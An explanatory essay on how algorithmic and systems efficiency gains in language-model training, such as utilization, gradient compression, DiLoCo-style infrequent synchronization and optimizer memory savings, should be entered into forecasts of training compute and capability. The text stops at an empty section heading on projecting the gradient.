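# How efficiency gains in language-model training enter forecasts of compute and capability

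## What a forecast of training compute is made of

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the model, which means running it on text, comparing its predictions with the actual text, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. The text comes in tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word. Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters. Its pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, covered 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

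Training a large language model takes arithmetic, memory to hold the numbers, and communication between thousands of chips. Forecasters mostly track the arithmetic. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and call the total for a model its training compute. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures speed in operations per second. Performance has risen fairly regularly with training compute, so forecasts of capability often start from forecasts of how much compute developers will use. Engineers have also found many ways to reduce memory use and communication, but it is far from obvious where those reductions belong in such a forecast.

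### The arithmetic of a training step

Training proceeds in steps, each on a batch of tokens. In the forward pass, the chips multiply a numerical representation of each token by the parameters, layer by layer, to produce a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the actual text. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. The gradient is the list of these results, one number per parameter.

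An optimizer turns the gradient into an update. The simplest one, stochastic gradient descent, moves each parameter a small distance against its gradient. Adam, the usual reference point for language models, also keeps two running averages per parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages are the optimizer state. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the chips must hold 140 billion of them in addition to the parameters.

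Large runs spread the batch over many chips. Under data parallelism, copies of the model process different slices of the data. Before each update, the chips sum their gradients and each receives the result, an exchange called an all-reduce. The gradient has one entry per parameter, so the chips exchange a lot of data at every step.

The arithmetic is easier to pin down than the traffic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the count that most later work uses. In the forward pass each of the N parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has gone through the reason layer by layer: every layer needs one matrix multiplication to find the gradient of its own parameters and another of the same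 size to pass the error signal to the layer before it. (The first layer can skip the second multiplication, which hardly matters in a deep network.) That adds 4N. For D tokens the total is

training compute ≈ 6ND.

This formula leaves out the optimizer's own arithmetic, which is negligible. Epoch AI counts 2 FLOP per parameter for an update with stochastic gradient descent and about 18 with Adam, but the update happens once per step, whereas the 6 FLOP per parameter recur for every token in the batch. *Apertus* (2025) reports a test of the full-scale setup for Apertus, an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, using 16.8 million tokens per step. At that size, the forward and backward passes take about 100 million FLOP per parameter, and Adam takes 18. The optimizer does use a lot of memory, but halving its state leaves 6ND unchanged unless doing so also alters how many tokens the model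 needs.

For Apertus, the approximation gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developers' more detailed count is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about 7 percent higher. Attention is the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, and the rule leaves out the part of it whose compute grows with the context length, the amount of text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term because it is small when the model's width is well above a twelfth of the context length, which is not the case for very long contexts.

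The rule also assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a small part of the network, so only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters are active for each token. N therefore has to be the active count, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Beam's pretraining. Using the total count would overstate the compute by a factor of about 21.

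### From money to FLOP

The 6ND rule is the demand side: what a given model on given data requires. A forecast of future runs usually approaches from the supply side, through money. Up to the choice of currency, this is an identity:

training compute = spending on the run × peak FLOP per dollar × utilization.

For rented chips, peak FLOP per dollar is the chip's peak speed times 3,600 seconds, divided by the hourly rent. For chips that a developer owns, it is price-performance (the peak FLOP/s of hardware per dollar) times the seconds of service over which the developer spreads the purchase price. Utilization is the share of peak speed that the run turns into useful model arithmetic. The same quantity in physical terms is

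training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training.

*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports enough about a small Italian model to fill in every term. The project used about 250,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which comes to €500,000 at an assumed €2 an hour. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which is 1.12 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour or 5.6 × 10¹⁷ per euro. At that speed, the budget would have bought 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The team's total is 5.7 × 10²², about 20 percent of that. Pretraining took most of the hours and averaged 21 percent utilization, while a later phase with more irregular data ran at 8 percent. The model has 3 billion active parameters and trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 4.5 × 10²². This is a fifth below the figure from chip-hours, about the gap one should expect from round numbers.

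Utilization is usually the term an outsider has to guess. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of models, calculates training compute for ImageGPT, an OpenAI model whose developers disclosed only "roughly 2500 V100-days". With a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 0.3, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP; with 0.5, it would be 1.35 × 10²². For this reason Epoch prefers to count operations where it can. It puts typical utilization for large distributed runs at 30 to 50 percent. Some recent disclosures are lower. EngGPT2's figure is 21 percent, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports 20 to 33 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus's successor.

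The utilization figure also depends on what goes into its numerator and denominator. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as tokens per second times FLOP per token, divided by peak speed. The numerator counts only the arithmetic the model requires. Developers short of memory often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from 6N to 8N FLOP per token, but only 6N counts. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) distinguishes model FLOPs utilization, which excludes this repeated work, from hardware FLOPs utilization, which includes it. Its method recomputed so little that the two were almost equal, at 56.3 and 57.0 percent for a trillion-parameter model. "Utilization" here means model FLOPs utilization. It also falls when chips wait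 for data from memory, even though a monitoring tool may show them as busy.

Peak speed, the denominator of utilization, depends on both the chip and the number format. Chips handle 4-bit numbers (FP4) faster than 16-bit ones (BF16), and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) points out that the utilization of FP4 training can exceed 100 percent when measured against the BF16 peak. A forecaster can treat a move to shorter numbers as either a faster chip or higher utilization, but mixing the two conventions can count the gain twice. The Apertus developers measured utilization against a nominal peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, which their chips could not reach under a power cap, so their percentages understate how well they used the machine.

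The terms of the identity multiply, so their growth factors do too. If spending triples, peak FLOP per dollar rises by half and utilization stays constant, training compute grows 4.5-fold. The logarithms of the growth factors add, so each term can be assigned a share of the growth. In Epoch AI's decomposition of the largest training runs, chip speed grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold, which multiply to 3.65-fold. The natural logarithms are 0.34, 0.52 and 0.43, which sum to 1.29, so the number of chips accounts for about 40 percent of the growth. (Estimated directly, training compute grew somewhat faster, 4.17-fold a year; the three series have gaps for different models.) Epoch left out utilization, which had data for only 22 models and a slight upward trend of 1.1-fold a year. The spending version of the identity also roughly holds without utilization.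 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, has training costs growing 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which multiply to about 5.2-fold, against a fivefold growth in compute.

### From FLOP to performance

Forecasters turn a compute forecast into a capability forecast with a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss was proportional to training compute raised to the power of about −0.05 when the developer chose the model size well. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 percent. Because the exponent is so small, progress by scale alone takes a lot of compute. Such exponents are fitted to a particular range of experiments, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that different regimes can have different exponents.

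Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, separated model size from data:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ.

E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training. With a fixed budget of C = 6ND, a larger model means fewer tokens, and the best split balances the two penalties. The fitted exponents α and β are close to each other. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant as budgets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion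 tokens with the same compute budget.

The training method improved between Gopher and Chinchilla, while the chips stayed the same. The natural way to measure such an improvement is by how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this as the compute-equivalent gain. If the new method is applied with training compute C, and the old method would have needed an estimated C′ to reach the same performance, the gain is C′/C. In the paper's toy example, the improved model does as well as an unimproved one with five times the training compute, so the gain is 5. The measure was devised for improvements made after pretraining, but it works generally.

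Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the training method's compute-equivalent gain over a fixed reference method. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, using a method with a gain of 3, the effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what the reference method would have needed to reach the same loss. The developer could instead use less compute, and match a 10²⁵ FLOP run of the reference method with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

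The idea goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). It multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in training efficiency for image classification, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Forecasts for language models have the same form. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies the 10,000-fold growth in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by about 80 to account for four years of better methods, assuming a threefold gain each year.

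Using a single multiplier for an efficiency gain is a simplification. It amounts to assuming that, on a plot of performance against the logarithm of compute, a better method shifts the whole curve sideways by the same distance. Epoch AI stresses that the curves need not be parallel. If they aren't, the gain varies with scale, and a value from small experiments may be wrong for large runs. The gain also depends on how performance is measured. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not be worth five times the compute overall, because extra training compute tends to improve performance broadly and many techniques do not.

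### Where a saving can act

With these pieces in place, there are four points at which a more economical way of training can enter.

1. The FLOP needed for a given performance. Chinchilla's split between parameters and tokens is an example. The fall in this quantity over time is algorithmic progress, which by the usual definition includes the effect of better data.
2. Utilization. The Apertus team found that its chips were exchanging many small messages during gradient communication, and merged them into fewer, larger ones. Training sped up, and the FLOP it required stayed the same.
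3. The cost of hardware per FLOP. A method that needs less memory, or tolerates slower links between chips, may let a developer rent cheaper equipment for the same arithmetic.
4. The largest feasible run. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models of more than a billion parameters with Adafactor, an optimizer with a smaller state than Adam's, "due to memory constraints". For them memory decided which models they could train at all with a given setup.

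Improvements in utilization, hardware cost or feasible size are systems gains. They make training faster or cheaper, or allow larger runs, without reducing the FLOP needed to reach a given performance. One technique can contribute to several of these gains. For example, freeing memory might allow a bigger batch, which keeps the chips busier, or a bigger model. Researchers who benchmark such techniques measure the quantities separately. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a test of automated research on language models, scores training FLOP and peak memory as separate targets and excludes optimizer updates from its FLOP count.

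The literature on algorithmic progress draws the boundary less clearly. Hernandez and Brown noted that the dollar cost of a fixed result reflects better algorithms but also better chips, cheaper cloud services and higher utilization. Dollar cost can therefore fall much faster than FLOP. In a public contest, the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60, while they found only a tenfold fall in the FLOP for the same target over four years. They chose to count FLOP because their bottleneck had usually been arithmetic rather than memory or communication, and they acknowledged that this left out gains from utilization, better low-level code and lower precision.

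*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes algorithmic improvements more broadly. Its introduction includes software frameworks and FlashAttention, which computes exactly the same attention result with less memory traffic. But the paper estimates the rate of progress from each model's parameters, training tokens, date and performance. FlashAttention by itself doesn't change the parameters, the tokens or what the model learns from them, so its direct effect cannot show up in that estimate. Any effect it has would appear in utilization or in the size of the runs that developers attempt.

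EngGPT2 illustrates how much a wrong entry can distort a forecast. Its pretraining averaged 21 percent utilization and reached 31 percent at its best. If better communication between chips had kept utilization at 31 percent throughout, the same money would have bought 8.2 × 10²² FLOP instead of 5.5 × 10²², and effective compute would also have risen by a factor of 1.48. A forecaster who assumes constant utilization and measures algorithmic progress in FLOP misses this gain. A forecaster who raises utilization and also credits the improvement to algorithms counts the gain twice and gets a factor of 2.2. Forecasters can make either mistake with methods that shrink the gradients chips exchange or the optimizer state they store. For each method, one has to ask at which of the four points it acts and whether forecasters enter it there.

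## Sending less gradient data between chips

Data parallelism needs an all-reduce at every step, because the copies of the model stay identical only if all workers (single chips, or groups of chips that share one copy) apply the same update. To reduce this communication, researchers have tried sending only some entries of the gradient, using fewer bits for each entry, sending a smaller approximation of the whole gradient, and exchanging less often. How much these methods help depends on how long the ordinary exchange takes.

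### The cost of an all-reduce

Take n workers and a model with N parameters. In the usual form of the all-reduce, each worker divides its gradient into n equal pieces and takes charge of one of them. The workers first pass partial sums around until each has the complete sum for its own piece. For this, each worker receives n − 1 messages of N/n numbers. They then pass the finished pieces around until everyone has all of them, which takes another n − 1 messages of the same length. In total each worker receives

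2 × (n − 1) × N/n ≈ 2N numbers.

With four workers this is 1.5N each, and with a thousand it is 1.998N. Adding workers therefore hardly changes the traffic per worker.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* that n workers passing partial sums to one another must send at least 2(n − 1) messages, or about two each, to add up a single entry of the gradient and share the result. The workers must exchange at least n − 1 messages before any of them has the full sum, and the other n − 1 workers must then each receive at least one more. Network switches that add up numbers in transit avoid this limit and can cut the traffic by about half.

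For a model with 10 billion parameters and gradients in 2-byte numbers, each worker receives 2 × 10 billion × 2 bytes, or 40 GB, per step, which takes 0.8 seconds over a 50 GB/s link. A chip running at 400 trillion FLOP/s needs about 4 seconds to do the arithmetic for 27,000 tokens. If the exchange starts only when the arithmetic ends, the step takes 4.8 seconds. Compressing the gradient 100-fold shortens the exchange to 0.008 seconds and the step to 4.008 seconds, so training runs about 1.2 times as fast. Compressing it a million-fold would give about the same speedup, because the arithmetic would still take 4 seconds.

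The backward pass produces the gradient of the last layer first, and well-tuned software sends it while the chips are still working on the earlier layers. In this example, the 0.8 seconds of traffic fits easily into the backward pass, except for the last piece. The step therefore takes about 4 seconds with or without compression. If compressing and decompressing the gradient takes extra time, compression makes the step slower.

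Compression saves much more time on a slow link. At 1 GB/s the exchange takes 40 seconds, and only a small part of it can overlap with the arithmetic. The same 100-fold compression now shortens the step from a little over 40 seconds to about 4. The speed-up also depends on the number of tokens per worker, because more tokens lengthen the arithmetic but leave the 40 GB exchange unchanged.

### Sending only the largest entries

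At any given step most entries of a gradient are small. Sparsification means sending only the large ones. The best-known early version comes from Lin, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Gradient Compression*. At each step every worker does the following:

1. It adds its new gradient to a running total that it keeps for each parameter.
2. It finds the 0.1 percent of totals with the largest absolute values.
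3. It sends those values along with their positions, and resets them to zero in its own record.
4. It keeps all the other totals for later steps.

With error feedback, a worker stores the gradient it has not sent and adds it to the next message. If a parameter has a steady gradient of 0.01 and the threshold is 1, the worker sends nothing for that parameter for about 100 steps, then sends the whole accumulated amount. No gradient is lost, but much of it arrives late. In the experiments, most parameters received an update only every 600 to 1,000 steps.

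Such delays harm training. The plain version of the scheme lost more than a percentage point of accuracy on a small image-recognition task. One cause is momentum, the decaying average of past gradients that many optimizers use. An optimizer that receives 100 steps' worth of gradient at once treats it all as new. Lin and colleagues therefore had each worker apply momentum before accumulating gradients, and reset the momentum to zero for each entry it had just sent. They also had workers send 25 percent of the entries at first, and lowered the share to 0.1 percent over a warm-up period.

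With these corrections, the results matched those of ordinary training. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, compression shrank the gradient message by a factor of 277, from 97 MB to 0.35 MB, and accuracy was 76.15 percent, compared with 75.96 percent without compression. For a language model of about 49 million parameters, the message shrank by a factor of 462, and perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 72.24, compared with 72.30 without compression. Both models predate the architecture of today's language models, and the language model was trained on fewer than a million words. The speed-ups were estimated with a performance model, which predicted that AlexNet, an older image classifier, would train faster on 64 machines over a 1 Gbit/s network with compression than over a 10 Gbit/s network without it.

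The method sends one gradient entry in a thousand, but its compression ratio is several hundred, partly because it must also send each entry's position. Each value takes 32 bits and the count of zeros before it takes another 16, which limits the ratio to about 667.

Sparsification causes a more serious problem in the exchange itself, because workers pick different entries and a partial sum gains entries as it passes between them. Many implementations therefore replace the all-reduce with an all-gather, in which each worker receives every other worker's message in full. With a compression ratio of c, each worker receives data equivalent to (n − 1)N/c numbers, which grows with the number of workers, n. At 96 workers and a ratio of 100, each worker receives 0.95N, only about half of the 2N it would receive without compression.

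### Spending fewer bits on each entry

Quantization keeps every entry and rounds it to a shorter format. The most extreme version, signSGD, sends only the sign of each entry, which takes 1 bit instead of 32. The receivers take a majority vote on each parameter's direction. Because each entry needs at least 1 bit, quantization alone can shrink the data at most 32-fold, or 16-fold for developers who already exchange 16-bit gradients. Workers can again keep the rounding error as error feedback.

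Error feedback is hard to combine with Adam, because Adam divides a running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Once an error has been squared, adding it back at the next step no longer cancels it. In 1-bit Adam, which Tang and colleagues published in 2021, the workers run ordinary Adam for a while and then freeze the average of squares. From then on they exchange only the signs of the running average of gradients plus a common scale, and each worker stores its own rounding errors. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* still described one-bit updates as unproven at scale. The large runs over slow networks have mostly used 8, 4 or 2 bits.

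Majority voting has the same problem with the all-reduce as sparsification, because combining the results of partial votes can give a different result from counting all the votes together. With an all-gather among 96 workers, each would receive 95/32 of N, or about 3N, which is more than the uncompressed exchange requires.

### Sending two thin matrices

The gradient of a typical layer is a matrix, with 16.8 million entries if the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Low-rank compression approximates it by the product of two thin matrices, each with 4,096 rows and only a few columns. With four columns each (rank 4), the two matrices have 32,768 entries in total, 1/512 as many as the original.

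Finding the best such approximation at every step would be slow. PowerSGD, the standard method, improves on the previous step's approximation instead. Each worker adds its stored error to its gradient matrix M, then multiplies M by a thin matrix Q that all workers share from the step before. An all-reduce sums the resulting thin matrices into one, P, and the workers make its columns perpendicular and equally long. Each then multiplies the transpose of M by P, and a second all-reduce gives the new Q. All workers rebuild the same approximation from P and Q, update their parameters with it, and keep the difference from their own M for the next step. (Projection onto a few directions can also save memory, which is a separate use.)

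PowerSGD works with the all-reduce because every worker multiplies its matrix M by the same matrix Q, so adding up the MQ's gives the same result as adding up the M's first and then multiplying. However, a gradient may not be close to any matrix of rank 4, and the multiplications take time. *On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2021) measured the compression ratio and the added time for ResNet-50. At rank 4, the ratio was 72, and compressing and decompressing took 45 milliseconds. At rank 16, the ratio was 19 and they took 130 milliseconds, compared with about 122 milliseconds for the backward pass. The paper also notes that ranks this low have worked on small datasets but can reduce accuracy on large ones.

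### Compression against well-tuned data parallelism

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether compression trains models faster than a good implementation of ordinary training, in which the all-reduce overlaps the backward pass. They tried signSGD, PowerSGD and a sparsification method on two image classifiers and on BERT, an early language model with a 418 MB gradient. They used up to 96 Nvidia V100 chips, with network links of about 10 Gbit/s. Compression made training faster in only six of more than 200 setups.

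Part of the explanation is that there was little time to save. Even for BERT on 96 chips, a step took only about 200 milliseconds longer than it would have with instantaneous communication. Compression can speed up a step only if its own work takes less time than that. Compression also uses the chip's arithmetic units, so running it during the backward pass slows both down, whereas an ordinary all-reduce leaves those units almost entirely available. The methods that needed an all-gather did worst. On 96 chips, a step of ResNet-101, the larger image classifier, took 262 milliseconds without compression and 1,042 with signSGD, even though signSGD compresses gradients 32-fold.

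Compression sped up training where communication was heaviest relative to arithmetic. PowerSGD at rank 4 trained BERT about 19 percent faster on 96 chips. It trained ResNet-101 42.5 percent faster with 16 images per chip and 25.7 percent faster with 32, but 6.3 percent slower with 64. A performance model fitted to these measurements predicted that PowerSGD would speed up ResNet-101 on 64 chips only at network speeds below 8.2 Gbit/s. The model also implied that at 10 Gbit/s a compression ratio of 4 or less would be enough to remove the communication bottleneck, so the much higher ratios in the literature gave no further speedup.

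These numbers are old, and every model in the study fitted on a single V100. Chips and networks have become much faster since, so the break-even speed for a current model could be very different. Compression can still save at most the communication time that does not overlap with computation, minus the time compression itself takes. The study also favored compression, because it timed individual steps and assumed that compression did not harm accuracy.

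*Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios* (2024) proposes judging a compression method by how long training takes to reach a target accuracy, compared with ordinary training that exchanges 16-bit gradients. Many studies use a 32-bit baseline instead, which doubles every reported compression ratio, since switching to 16-bit gradients would halve the data by itself.

### Exchanging less often

Compression makes each message smaller, but the workers still communicate at every step. DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, has them communicate only every H steps. The idea comes from federated learning, where phones train a shared model without uploading their data. One round goes as follows:

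1. All replicas of the model start from the same parameters. Each replica may run on a whole data center, with ordinary data parallelism inside it.
2. Each replica takes H ordinary steps on its own data, usually with Adam.
3. Each replica subtracts its new parameters from the shared starting point. An all-reduce averages these differences.
4. An outer optimizer treats the average as if it were a gradient and uses it, with momentum, to move the shared parameters. All replicas continue from there.

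The replicas never exchange their Adam statistics, and each must keep a copy of the last shared parameters. With H = 30, traffic between replicas falls 30-fold.

DiLoCo is a different procedure from ordinary training, which compression with error feedback is meant to imitate. Its main weakness is that the replicas drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that as the number of local steps grows, the average difference becomes a worse approximation of the update that tightly synchronized training would have made. Adding replicas also makes the approximation worse.

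The most systematic measurement is by Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and tuned the learning rates and batch size separately for ordinary data parallelism and for each number of replicas. They used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table gives the final loss of ordinary data parallelism and how far DiLoCo with H = 30 ended above or below it.

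| Parameters | Loss, data parallelism | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 million | 3.167 | −0.1% | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

The penalty for using several replicas shrank steadily as models grew, up to 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo scales better than data parallelism, but the largest runs only partly support this. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with two replicas still beat data parallelism, but with four replicas its penalty was no smaller than at 2.4 billion. Models at the two largest sizes were trained with predicted settings and no further tuning, so it is hard to say whether the trend had ended.

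In the column for one replica, DiLoCo did better than ordinary training at every size. This is surprising because a single replica has no others to communicate with, so DiLoCo saves no traffic. With one replica, DiLoCo amounts to Adam with an extra momentum step every 30 steps, and that step is a modest improvement by itself. It also makes training tolerate larger batches, so a developer can use more chips at once.

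Synchronizing less often than every 30 steps raised the loss further, though less so for larger models. Charles and colleagues simulated the network speed needed to keep chips computing for a given share of the time. (Papers on DiLoCo call this share compute utilization, but it is based on time rather than FLOP, unlike utilization as defined above.) For a model with 10 billion parameters, ordinary data parallelism needs 105 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing half of the time, and DiLoCo with H = 100 needs 1.4 Gbit/s. Keeping them computing 95 percent of the time requires 222 and 23 Gbit/s, respectively. Sending data 100 times less often lowers the required network speed 75-fold in the first case and about tenfold in the second.

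DiLoCo still benefits from a fast link, partly because it sends the entire model in one burst while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them at staggered times. Training continues while a fragment is in transit, and the replicas apply the result a few steps late. According to Epoch AI, these changes, combined with sending the data as 4-bit numbers, reduce the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with plain data parallelism.

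Replicas in Streaming DiLoCo still have to stay in sync, so one broken chip can hold up all of them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes that constraint by letting each replica train at its own speed. Replicas exchange fragments with a central synchronizer, which waits briefly for late replicas and then proceeds without them. The synchronizer gives more weight to replicas that have processed more tokens.

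A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with eight replicas averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 with data parallelism. Results were also close at 2 and 9 billion parameters, and bandwidth needs were about two orders of magnitude lower. However, Acker and colleagues reported in 2025 that their variant of DiLoCo already did worse than data parallelism in pretraining.

For very large clusters, tolerating failures may matter more than needing less bandwidth. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. The cluster was doing useful steps for 58 percent of the time with data parallelism that can continue on the remaining chips, and for 88 percent with Decoupled DiLoCo using eight replicas. That would make a run about 1.5 times as fast without changing the FLOP it needs. However,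 the real experiments used only thousands of chips, and the assumed failure rate was deliberately harsh.

### The largest runs over slow links

The need for low-communication training is clearest when a run is spread over the ordinary internet. According to Epoch AI, a typical home connection uploads about 60 Mbit/s, and at that speed plain data parallelism would take about 5,000 years to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, and showed that DiLoCo with 8-bit exchanges makes training over the internet practical. The machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronized for 8.3 minutes, so they were computing 82 percent of the time.

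Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join, and up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Their method, SparseLoCo, combines several of the ideas above. Each participant takes 30 local steps and computes the difference from the shared parameters, as in DiLoCo. It then splits the result into chunks of 4,096 entries, sends the 64 largest in each chunk, and keeps the rest as error feedback. Each entry sent uses 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication on average, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time.

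Quality is harder to assess, because nobody trained a 72-billion-parameter model on the same data in the ordinary way. The closest comparisons are K2, with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.5 for K2 and 65.6 for Llama 2. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 percent against 82.9 for K2 and 84.3 for Llama 2. The models were trained on different data, and the last phase of Covenant-72B's training included a lot of instruction, mathematics and code data, so better data could have hidden a loss of quality from the sparse communication.

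Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports an early run pretraining a 100-billion-parameter model over the internet at roughly 65 percent of the speed of an equivalent data center. The run splits the model's layers into 16 stages on different machines, so much of its traffic is intermediate results rather than gradients.

By the 6ND rule, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a fourteenth of what Apertus took. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest runs overall, although their compute was growing much faster, at about 20-fold a year. Whether bandwidth allows a run is a separate question from how much larger runs can get with better communication.

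### Compression ratio, speed-up and compute-equivalent gain

Reports on these methods tend to feature the compression ratio, the size of the uncompressed message divided by that of the compressed one, but this ratio depends on what is counted. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues give a ratio of more than 146, because each chunk shrinks from 4,096 entries of 32 bits to 64 entries of 14 bits. Against 16-bit numbers the ratio would be 73. The figure of 146 also leaves out the effect of synchronizing only every 30 steps, which would raise it to about 4,400. But each participant downloads the messages of up to 19 others, and counting the data it receives, the reduction relative to a 32-bit all-reduce at every step is about 440-fold. The company 0G, which promotes a rival system called DiLoCoX, puts the 146 next to its own system's "357x vs AllReduce" under the heading of communication efficiency,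 but that comparison is meaningless unless both figures include the same things.

The speed-up is the time per token under ordinary training divided by the time per token under the new method. It depends on the network, the chips and the batch as much as on the method. In the worked example, a compression ratio of 100 gave speed-ups of 1.2, 1 and 10. For ResNet-101, a ratio of 32 gave a speed-up of 0.25, meaning training took four times as long.

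Neither number measures how much the model learns from each token. The compute-equivalent gain does, and for low-communication methods it can be below 1. The results of Charles and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Under ordinary training, their loss fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.095. Since tokens grew in step with parameters, compute grew with the square of the parameter count, so the exponent for compute is half as large, about −0.048. At 2.4 billion parameters, training with eight replicas ended with a loss 1.1 percent higher than ordinary training. Making up for this would take about 25 percent more compute, so the gain is about 0.8. At 90 million parameters, the same calculation gives about 0.53. With one replica at 2.4 billion parameters, it gives about 1.08, which means that a method designed to save bandwidth also made a small algorithmic improvement.

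Epoch AI reads the same experiments slightly less favorably, estimating that going from one to eight nodes hurts performance as much as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. Naively extrapolating this to 10,000 nodes would mean needing six times the FLOP for the same performance. No experiment has come close to that many replicas, so the figure suggests only the direction of the effect.

The time to reach a given performance falls by a factor equal to the speed-up multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that, in the worked example, training with eight replicas cuts traffic 100-fold and has a compute-equivalent gain of 0.8. On the fast link without overlap, the product is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the run takes about 4 percent longer than ordinary training. On the slow link, the product is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so a run that would have taken most of a year takes about a month. In both cases the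 run needs 25 percent more FLOP to reach the same loss, so the method counts as negative algorithmic progress.

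## Using less memory for gradients and optimizer state

Chips have to store gradients as well as exchange them, and Adam's optimizer state, which consists of two running averages, takes up even more memory. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama model takes at least 58 GB: 14 GB for the parameters, 42 GB for the gradient and optimizer state, and 2 GB for the activations, which are intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass needs again. *Fira* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) splits the 42 GB into 14 GB for the gradient and 28 GB for the optimizer state.

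This budget assumes 16-bit numbers and a single sequence of 2,048 tokens. Many developers keep Adam's averages as 32-bit numbers, which doubles the optimizer state to 56 GB. *Unbiased Gradient Low-Rank Projection* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed for a model with 70 billion parameters at about 1.2 TB. That is 17 bytes per parameter, about twice as many as in the budget above, and eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB each could hold only about half of it. The memory for activations grows with the number of tokens a chip processes at once, and shrinking the optimizer state does not reduce it.

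### Projecting the gradient

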